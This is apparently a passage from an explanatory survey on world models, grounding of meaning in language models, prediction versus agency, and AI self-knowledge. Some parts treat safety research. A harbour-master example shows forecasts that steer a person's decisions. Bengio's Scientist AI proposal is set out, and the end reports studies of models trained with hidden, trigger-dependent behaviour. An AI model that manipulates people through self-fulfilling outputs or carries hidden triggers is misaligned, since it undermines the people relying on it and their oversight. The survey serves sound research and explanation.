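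He also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent's choices aren't random. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as one drop in the battery or several searches in a row without a drop. If the true probability of a drop is 0.3, the probability of three searches without one is 0.34, and of four, 0.24. An optimal robot will therefore choose three searches without a drop over a single drop, but a single drop over four searches without one. These two choices place the probability of a drop between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the earlier procedure gave with ten trials. The experiment in the 2025 paper had already used choices of this kind, and Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

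### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues require much less of an agent and reach a weaker conclusion. They treat the agent and its environment as two connected machines without randomness, each with its own state. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees.

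The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, which is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once in it. For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below, turns it off at 24 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, it warms to 24 and then cools back to 20. The regulating set contains eight combinations: "on" with 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees, and "off" with 21, 22, 23 or 24.

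A belief, in this framework, is a set of states that the environment might be in, without probabilities. One can get from regulation to beliefs and back again:

1. For each inner state of the agent, let its belief be all the environment states that the regulating set pairs with it. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees.
2. If a belief is true now, the next one will be true as well, because the system can't leave the regulating set. At 23 degrees with the heater on, the room warms to 24 and the thermostat switches to "off", which it pairs with 21 to 24 degrees.
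3. Every combination in the regulating set is also in the good set. So whenever the belief is true, the agent is succeeding.
4. Conversely, suppose that someone attributes beliefs to an agent, at least one of which allows some state, and that they have the properties in steps 2 and 3. The combinations that these beliefs allow then form a regulating set, so the agent is a good regulator.

The beliefs depend on the observer's choices. The largest regulating set for this thermostat pairs "on" with 19 to 24 degrees and "off" with 20 to 25. Someone who chose that set would attribute vaguer beliefs to the same device. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and describe a model as part of a stance an observer can take towards a system, much like Dennett's intentional stance. They add that the patterns that make this interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

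An attributed model has to be detailed when different situations call for different actions. The doorstop's model is trivial, since it consists of one unchanging belief, perhaps that no gust is stronger than the doorstop can withstand. But suppose a detective has to arrest the right person, and the suspects are the butler, the cook and the gardener. If the good set contains only correct arrests, the state "arrest the butler" can be paired only with the butler's guilt. The detective therefore needs a different inner state for each culprit, and clues that lead to the right one.

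### What "has a model" means in each theorem

The theorems use the word "model" for different things:

| Result | What the system does well | What the model is | Can it be trivial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Keeps the outcome as predictable as possible | A response that depends on the system's state | Yes, the response can always be the same |
| Richens and Everitt | Adapts to changes in every variable | Causal arrows and their probabilities | Not if regret is low |
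| Richens and colleagues | Achieves many goals with several steps | The probability of each next state, given the present state and an action | Not at great depth, but immediate goals require no model |
| Cifuentes | The same, even with random choices or hidden states | The same | Not at great depth with a failure rate below 0.5 |
| Virgo and colleagues | Stays within the good set | A set of possible environment states for each inner state | Yes, as with the doorstop |

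The thermostat's belief is about the present temperature. It doesn't include what would happen if the heater stayed on for another hour, which the observer already knows from the description of the room. The theorem about goals recovers this kind of information about the effects of actions. A system can therefore have a model in Virgo and colleagues' sense without having a world model that predicts the results of actions.

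### Whether a world model requires acting

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent has a world model. They don't prove the converse, that only something that acts can have one, so their result leaves open whether a system that never acts could have a world model too.

Their own experiment provides a counterexample. The procedure outputs a table of transition probabilities, which anyone could load into a program that predicts what would happen after each action but never takes one. The program would have a world model that it did not acquire by acting.

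The agents in the experiment learned from a record of random actions, but a different machine could have produced the same record. The theorems don't specify where an agent's knowledge comes from, and the blind robot that knows about its battery is an extreme example. Richens and Everitt do show that the learner's data and assumptions must be enough to determine which variables cause which. Observing two variables together is usually not enough, so a learner may need further assumptions or data from interventions, which someone else can carry out.

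### Whether the model includes the agent

The theorems also do not show that a competent agent must have a model of itself. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) can include facts about the agent's body, such as whether a robot's battery is low. But it takes the action as given, so it is not a model of the robot's policy. It also does not describe the computer that chooses the actions.

The other theorems don't fill this gap. Richens and Everitt recover a causal model of the environment's variables and exclude changes to the decision itself. Virgo and colleagues treat even an organism that regulates its own body temperature as having a model of its environment, not of itself.

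Richens and colleagues assume the weakest kind of self-model in their 2025 theorem rather than derive it. A robot that has to complete exactly ten searches must keep some record of the searches it has made, and the transition function takes the action as a separate input.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. It therefore doesn't cover the household robot that needs the strongest kind of self-model to protect its computer from a burst pipe.

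## What the inner states of language models refer to, 2020 to 2026

The theorems about world models cover systems that pursue goals. A large language model spends most of its training on a simpler task, in a stage called pre-training. It receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The model's predictions don't affect what text it receives next, so at this stage it resembles the weather-forecasting program more than an agent, although it has no barometer or other instrument to measure the world directly.

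### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

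Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in exchanges that looked similar. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she is talking about. The argument behind the story goes roughly as follows:

1. The form of language is whatever one can observe of it, such as marks or sounds.
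2. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. These intents concern something outside language.
3. The octopus receives expressions but never the intents that go with them.
4. It therefore can't learn the relation between the two.

Bender and Koller also apply this to Java, taking a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. A model trained only on source code is trained on many programs but never on what they do when run.

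The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that A will eventually detect the octopus. The 2019 language model GPT-2 failed the test with the bear, replying "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story with an octopus that A may never detect. The claim about meaning remains, and it depends on step 2. Even if step 2 is right, it doesn't require a body, because Bender and Koller count bank accounts and file systems among the things that intents can be about.

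### Meaning from the relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that reference determines meaning. Their example is the postage stamp, which could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or, for intelligent ants, be made of pheromones. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so they can't determine the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think the concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. For example, when credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

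This is the inferential-role approach applied to language models, although Piantadosi and Hill keep reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They think the octopus has parts of the concept of a coconut but lacks others, such as what one looks like. They treat whether a system can learn these roles by predicting text as an empirical question. They compare learning them this way to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, since human concepts produced the text just as gravity produced the movements.

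Colour words provide some evidence. Piantadosi and Hill cite two studies. In one, a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of similarities between colours. In the other, language models needed only a few examples of words paired with actual colours to match the remaining words to their colours.

Compass directions show why a few examples can matter so much. Going clockwise, they run north, east, south and west, each a quarter-turn from the last. These relations still hold if every word moves round one place, so that "north" means east. Labelling one direction correctly rules out the three wrong arrangements. A whole language contains many more relations, such as the sun rising in the east, and these exclude most relabellings without any labelled examples. But Putnam's Twin Earth suggests that they can't exclude all of them, since "water" plays the same role on Earth and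 Twin Earth but refers to different substances.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

People often refer to things they know almost nothing about. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, who reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

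Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history. Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano, and the ants don't. The words in a language model's training text also have such histories, so the text contains more than form alone. Step 3 of the octopus argument therefore doesn't give a reason to deny reference, because a word's history can determine what a speaker refers to even if the speaker has no access to that history.

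They leave open whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and perhaps an implicit representation of oneself as a member. Such a representation would be a self-model, which the theories of content from before 2020 didn't require.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to write things like "Get me out of here!", and most people would probably say that he refers to Peano when he writes Peano's name. The case makes it plausible that one can refer to things without having sensed them. But Izzy's messages affect the replies he gets, so he is an agent in a digital environment, and his case is weaker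 evidence about a system that has only predicted text.

In a 2022 survey of language processing researchers, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The vector grounding problem

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, while Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerned programs that manipulate symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who revised their paper in 2025, call the new version the vector grounding problem. They ask how a vector could be about something in the world without depending on anyone's interpretation, and separate five things that researchers call grounding:

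| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding of the word |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that every kind of grounding except referential grounding connects one representation to another, which leaves open how any representation connects to something in the world, such as a dog. It makes a partial exception for logical words such as "and". To explain referential grounding, the paper draws on teleosemantic theories. On this account, an inner state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state because it carries that information, and the state has the function of carrying it.

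Carrying information is the easiest of these. People can think about enriched uranium without having handled it, and a language model is likewise connected to uranium through the people who wrote about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that people's practice of referring to things leaves patterns in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside the model.

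Function is harder, because pre-training rewards only the right next token. If the text comes from a forum for people who think the Earth is flat, a model that predicts "flat" has done its job perfectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns later training, in which people compare the model's answers. One common method, direct preference optimisation, reduces this quantity for each pair of answers:

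loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here *w* is the answer that people preferred and *l* is the one they rejected. π₀ is the probability the model gave an answer before this training, and π is the probability it gives that answer now. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", people prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", and β is 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", the loss falls to 0.22.

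If people judge a language model's answers by their accuracy, training favours inner states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking facts about the world, and that a model can have them even if it sometimes gets the facts wrong.

But the formula has no term for Australia, which affects the result only through the people who chose between the answers. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital, the same training would favour "Sydney". So one could say that the states' function is to track what the judges believe, which is the same problem as that of the frog and the pellet. A defender can reply that the developers care about the judges' choices only as a guide to the truth, but then the function depends partly on the developers' purposes.

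The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection, that a fairly marginal stage of training could hardly determine whether there is meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that meaning and impressive performance are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training may be enough for meaning in some domains. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions.

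### The objection from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what she said.

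They agree that Luke can refer to Peano, but only because he implicitly intends to use the name as others do. As the philosopher Saul Kripke observed, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

Their case that models lack such intentions is weaker. They point out that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true when the word enters the network, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that pre-training encourages vectors that vary with context. The two uses can therefore differ in later layers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe an implicit intention as a connection from inner representations to behaviour, and researchers can investigate whether a model has such connections.

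Their strongest argument is a thought experiment in which the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If their text had the same statistics as real English text, the model would have the same weights and outputs, so its weights don't depend on what the words mean.

The English* argument is a serious objection to the view that relations within text are enough for reference, but a weaker one to theories that appeal to history. Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth are alike inside, yet few philosophers conclude that Oscar's word "water" means nothing. The case is also harder to construct than it sounds, because even if "rain" meant something else in English*, its speakers would have to write "it rained" in all the same places as we do. Whatever they were describing would therefore have to follow the same pattern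 as our weather.

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, a model's inner states could still be about something. A frog has no communicative intentions, but most theories of content allow that a state in its visual system represents something.

### The network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiments alone. In an influential early experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The network received only the names of squares, in order. The main training set had 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal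 moves at random. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, which are small, separate programs that predict something, here the contents of each square, from a network's internal activity. Their best probes got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when they used an untrained network. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, did much worse. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the network recorded discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever was about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes could easily read the board in those terms.

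To check that the network used this information, both groups also edited its activity. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in this way, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Arghal and colleagues did not make this kind of edit in their study of a much larger language model.

The Othello network also learned to track its environment without acting in it. Its predictions during training had no effect on the recorded games. This is evidence that a system does not need to act in an environment to acquire a model of it, at least when the environment is small and has strict rules.

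### Accurate predictions without the right model

Later tests checked whether such networks have the whole structure right. If two routes lead to the same street corner, a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different corners, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. A network can predict single turns well and still fail these tests.

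Keyon Vafa and colleagues tried this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), with networks trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the maps the researchers reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the turns chosen by a network trained on shortest routes, the share of routes it completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two thirds. Networks trained on random routes did much better, probably because their training data included many more ways of getting from one place to another.

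In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues asked what a network builds on when it learns something new. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the forces between the bodies. Newton's law of gravitation states that this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

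The forces the network predicted didn't follow this law. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its answers, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and some left out distance. A network can predict a planet's position on a circular orbit by moving it through the same angle at each step, without any information about force. The network seems to have relied on such shortcuts, which were good enough for its original task.

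The same study tested networks trained on Othello. When they learned to output the whole board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. This is consistent with the earlier probes, which showed that information about the board was present, but it suggests that the networks relied more on what mattered for the next move. The results are a reason for caution about inferring a world model from accurate predictions. They don't show how the large models of 2026 behave, because all of these networks were small and each was trained on one domain.

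### From a matching structure to content

A successful probe shows that an inner state carries information, and a successful edit shows that the network uses it. These are two of Coelho Mollo and Millière's three conditions for content. Neither result establishes the third, which is that the state has a function that makes it right or wrong about something.

They illustrate this with a variation on Swampman. Suppose an untrained network's random weights happen to match those of a trained network exactly. Every probe and every edit would give the same results in both networks. But on their account, the accidental copy's states are about nothing, at least until further training gives them functions. So if content depends on history, examining the weights alone cannot establish a state's content.

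The Othello network does have a history, and its training favoured states that led to accurate predictions. It is less clear whether those states represent the board or only which moves are legal next. On Shea's account, the answer depends on which of these explains the network's success. The moves that will be legal ten turns later depend on the whole board, which supports the view that the states represent the board. The errors in the 2025 study suggest that, at least in some networks, they represent only the legal next moves.

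### What images, tools and rewards change

Pictures give a model a more direct causal link to things than text does, but they don't necessarily give it a new function. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. If someone had captioned a photograph of a wolf "my dog", matching the two would have counted as correct in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore doubt that CLIP's states refer to anything.

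They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the model's weights don't change when the robot succeeds or fails, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. RT-2's developers, by contrast, trained the model further on robot actions, which favours states that carry information about the objects the robot handles.

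Ma and Narayanan similarly argue that a model that calls programs and receives their results is grounded in what those programs can do. A model that looks up today's air pressure gains a link to the weather that old text can't provide. If developers also reward it for writing programs that pass tests, it gets evidence of what programs do when they run, which Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked. This reward also weakens the objection that the model only tracks people's opinions, because the test results don't depend on what a judge believes about each answer.

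Training with rewards usually makes the model an agent, since it produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Under direct preference optimisation, the model can instead be like the kitten in the gondola, learning from a fixed list of paired answers that other systems wrote. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that such training can give inner states their function, someone has to compare the answers with the world, though this need not be the model.

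## Language models that predict and language models that act, 2019 to 2026

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, doubts that learning to predict text makes a system intelligent. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and endorsed John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton replied, "It doesn't change the world." A model in pre-training can't influence which tokens it receives.

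The discussion on the page *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes two replies to Sutton. One is that an intelligent system's goals need not be its own, since we can conceive of an intelligent servant. This reply applies to a model that follows instructions, but not to one that only predicts. The other is that a system without reward could become intelligent by reducing its prediction errors, because it would have to learn powerful abstractions to compress its data.

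### What Sutton thinks text leaves out

Sutton also argues that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel answered that a model can check its prediction against the next token. Sutton holds that the next token shows only what the model should have said, not how the world would respond to what it says.

This distinction is less sharp than Sutton suggests. If a laboratory notebook records that someone opened a valve and the pressure fell, a model that predicts the word "fell" has predicted the result of an action, although someone else performed it. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves also tracked the state of the board. But if nobody has recorded the result of an action, a model trained only on text can't perform the action to get that result.

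Sutton also complains that language models stop learning once people start using them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects that their weights never change during a conversation. Javed, his co-founder at a new company, accepts that new text changes a model's temporary state and so its next prediction. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games are an example of such adaptation, but they last only as long as the software around the model keeps them. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is a milder verdict than the one Sutton gave Patel.

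### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they think it can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because human data contains only what people already know.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, uses AlphaProof as its main example. AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that acting can take a system beyond the examples it was given, at least where a program can check every step, but it doesn't show that the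 human proofs were unnecessary.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion of it. For instance, an expert can read a cake recipe and judge whether the cake will be good, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tastes. If the expert underrates an unusual recipe, a system that learns from the expert will never discover how good it is. Silver and Sutton also imagine an agent that learned to reason only from human texts written 5,000 years ago. It might explain physical events through spirits, and it would need to test its ideas against the world to do better.

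Learning from experience does not require a body. Sutton says in the 2026 interview that a system that learns this way could operate entirely on the internet, for example to improve how data travels between computers.

### Models that already do both

Sutton's criticism of text prediction applies better to pre-training than to the leading models of 2026, which developers also train with rewards and connect to tools that run code or search the web. Patel raised the case of a language model that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics mostly involves computing the consequences of known rules, while in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences.

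The same model can count as an agent in one product but not in another. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes that an agent must measurably change its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. A basic chatbot that answers each message separately doesn't meet these criteria, but a system that connects the same model to a folder of code and a program that runs tests can.

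When a model like Astra explores a new game and works out the game's goal, we can't infer from its success what prediction alone would have achieved. Pre-training gave the model much of its knowledge, rewards changed how it uses that knowledge, and its notes carry information from one move to the next. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to compare models that differ in only one of them.

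### Four criteria for intelligence

Ma and Narayanan agree with Sutton that prediction isn't enough. They took their four criteria (motivation, prediction, a grasp of causality and learning from experience) from five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, Chollet's and one by the psychologist David Wechsler. They argue that a system that meets all four would be intelligent by all five definitions.

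Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that intelligence requires all four, because the four could together satisfy every definition although no single definition requires them all. Ma and Narayanan therefore add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. Legg and Hutter's definition supports them if achieving goals means more than making accurate forecasts. Chollet's is less clear, because it concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills. A forecasting program that learned to predict storms in an unfamiliar climate from ten days of readings would be acquiring a skill very efficiently. Ma and Narayanan say that this requires an understanding of utility, but the developers could measure the program's errors even if it didn't understand utility.

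Including motivation therefore settles much of the question in advance, because it excludes a pure predictor however much the predictor knows.

Ma and Narayanan also use motivation to argue for grounding. A motivated system has to rank some states above others, and they think this ranking must come from outside its symbols. But a chess program can rank won positions above lost ones using only a rule about symbols. They could reply that the game is the outside environment, but then any game with consistent rules would provide grounding, and the requirement would be much easier to meet.

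The criterion about causality has a similar problem. They say that understanding causes requires interaction, but they also accept that a system can learn physical concepts such as gravity from images alone. Perhaps they would count this as prediction rather than causal understanding. Even so, a system could also learn about causes from other people's interventions, such as the valve opening recorded in the laboratory notebook.

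They cite language models passing the Turing test as evidence that prediction needs no grounding. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4.5, the model that did best in the study they cite, on people's judgements of its answers. They hold that human feedback supplies grounding, so by their own account GPT-4.5 wasn't an ungrounded predictor.

Ma and Narayanan make a stronger case against requiring a body. They imagine a language model that has to earn a certain sum of money online within a fixed time. It offers to fix code, sells small programs, compares what each kind of work earns and does more of what pays best. A cooperative person transfers the money and gets past websites' checks for bots, but all the ideas must come from the model. The example makes it plausible that a system without a body could meet all four criteria, even if it sometimes needs a person to act for it. They concede that artificial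 intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a sufficiently rich digital environment is hard to build.

### A predictor that leaves itself out

Other researchers want to build a system that predicts extremely well and has no goals. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a "self-unaware" oracle. It would build a detailed world model and answer questions from it, but would not represent its own outputs as events that affect the world. He hoped that a system with no notion of influencing the world could not plan how to influence it.

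Such a program might contain a great deal of information about computers, just as it does about volcanoes, without connecting any of it to the calculation it is performing. It would lack even the weakest kind of self-model, since it would not mark its answers as its own actions.

The idea runs into trouble when people act on the answers. Suppose that a harbour master used to close the port on 26 per cent of days. A program now publishes the probability that he will close it, and he has come to rely on this figure so much that he closes the port whenever it is above 0.5. If the program ignores its own influence and prints 0.26 every day, he never closes the port, so the forecast is wrong. Two other forecasts would make themselves true:

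| Published probability of closing | What the harbour master does | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the port open | 0 |
| 0.26 | Leaves the port open | 0 |
| 1 | Closes the port | 1 |

If the developers test several versions and keep one whose forecasts come true, they may choose one that leads the harbour master to close the port every day. Their selection favours this influence even if the version has no representation of it.

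The need for accuracy also pushes the program to learn about its own role. To predict what the harbour master will do, it needs to predict the forecast he will read, which is its own output. If its data describes the forecasting service in enough detail, it could learn that the forecast is its own without anyone intending it to.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a more detailed design, which they call Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which presents the first version, separates three properties of agents: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of intelligence, very limited affordances and no goal-directedness. Under this definition of intelligence, unlike Sutton's, a system can be intelligent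 without having goals.

The proposal counts even a small bias as a preference. For example, a classifier that gives one category twice the weight of another has a preference, but one that only fits its observations does not. By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals, though its text may still describe what a person with goals would do.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the system would work:

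1. Software sorts the data into facts and acts of communication. If a hotel's website claims that its beach is never crowded, the software records that the website made this claim. It reserves factual statements for things such as direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses that the system has to evaluate.
2. A predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the data. It can answer immediately, or it can use an "Explainer" that suggests possible explanations, whose probabilities the predictor then estimates and combines.
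3. A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. It first asks the predictor how likely the release is to cause certain harms, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high.

The first step matters because a model that imitates text would complete the hotel's sentence with "never crowded". Suppose 20 per cent of beaches are never crowded, and hotels make this claim about 90 per cent of those beaches and 80 per cent of the others. After reading the claim, the predictor should give it a 0.18/(0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22, probability of being true. The claim is weak evidence because hotels usually make it whether or not it is true.

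Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its published answers. Developers must choose between versions using fixed data, so they couldn't keep the harbour program on the grounds that its forecasts came true. A later training run may include a record of what happened, but only as another observation to explain.

Bengio and colleagues allow the predictor to take its own influence into account. It treats a published answer as an intervention and estimates what would follow. In the harbour example, it would predict that publishing 0 leads to an open port and publishing 1 to a closed one. The scaffold would then choose between the two consistent forecasts by a rule that people can inspect. The predictor marks its own outputs and represents one small part of itself, its published answers, as a cause in the world,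 but it doesn't need to represent the computer it runs on.

Whether training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident is another matter. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this, under certain assumptions:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

One way to bound the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor is to group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. R may be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and C may be small because training never rewards the harm.

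The design is far from complete, because Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting software must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Their result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

### Choosing what to compute

In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems designed only to give answers will tend to lose out to agents, partly because thinking well involves choosing what to think about. If a proof needs six steps and there are 20 possibilities at each, there are 64 million sequences to check. A system that has learned which steps usually help can find the proof much faster, but to do this it must choose an action (which step to try), observe the result and choose again.

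The same difficulty arises for Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal compares searching for good theories to finding all the world's mountains with poor sight and only an altimeter. The searcher can't visit every spot and has to guess where to look next from the heights already measured. Similarly, the Explainer has to select which explanations to suggest, and this affects what the predictor evaluates.

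Reinforcement learning defines an agent loosely enough that such a search counts as one, with the system's own calculations as its environment. The objection is therefore right that a capable predictor will probably contain something that acts, but this doesn't mean the predictor has goals concerning anything outside itself. A search scored only on how well it fits a fixed set of data is no more rewarded for affecting the outside world than a chess program is. Bengio and colleagues accept that an unintended goal could still develop inside the network, and their case depends on their estimate that this would be rare.

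The difference between predicting and acting is harder to maintain when the system chooses which experiments people should run, a use the 2025 proposal lists. If experimenters follow its suggestions and report the results, the suggestions affect the world and determine what the system learns next. Whether the system has a goal then depends on how the scaffold scores the suggestions.

A user could also turn the predictor into an agent on purpose. In the method described in the 2025 proposal, the user repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out each answer, and includes the result in the next question. When the same predictor is used as a safeguard, it only evaluates other systems' actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer allows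 the installation only if the risks stay below set limits.

### Predicting one's own answers

Since 2024, researchers have tested how much language models know about themselves. Felix Binder and colleagues asked whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained models to predict features of their own answers in imagined situations, such as an answer's second character or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term benefit. As a control, they trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first model.

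Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly about 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly about 32 per cent. GPT-4o was the more capable model and had learned from the same examples, so Llama seemed to use information that the examples didn't contain. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often than its old.

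This is evidence for the middle kind of self-model, a model of one's own policy, though the self-model may be very simple. To predict the second letter of its answer, a language model could partly work out the answer and then pick out the letter, so the policy would serve as its own model. The models in this study did poorly at predicting features of longer answers.

In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald used a stricter comparison and found no evidence that language models have special access to themselves. They asked 21 open models about grammar and the next word in a sentence, then compared the answers with the probabilities that the models gave to the text. If a model had special access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The study used different tasks from Binder's, and Binder's models had been trained to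 predict their own behaviour.

Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe their own habits without being told about them. In one 2025 experiment, they trained GPT-4o to choose risky options over safe ones, without ever mentioning risk. The model then described its attitude with words such as "bold", while models trained to be cautious described themselves as cautious. A model trained to write insecure code also reported that its code was less secure. Some models could tell whether they had a habit that appeared only after a certain trigger, but they generally couldn't name the trigger when asked directly.

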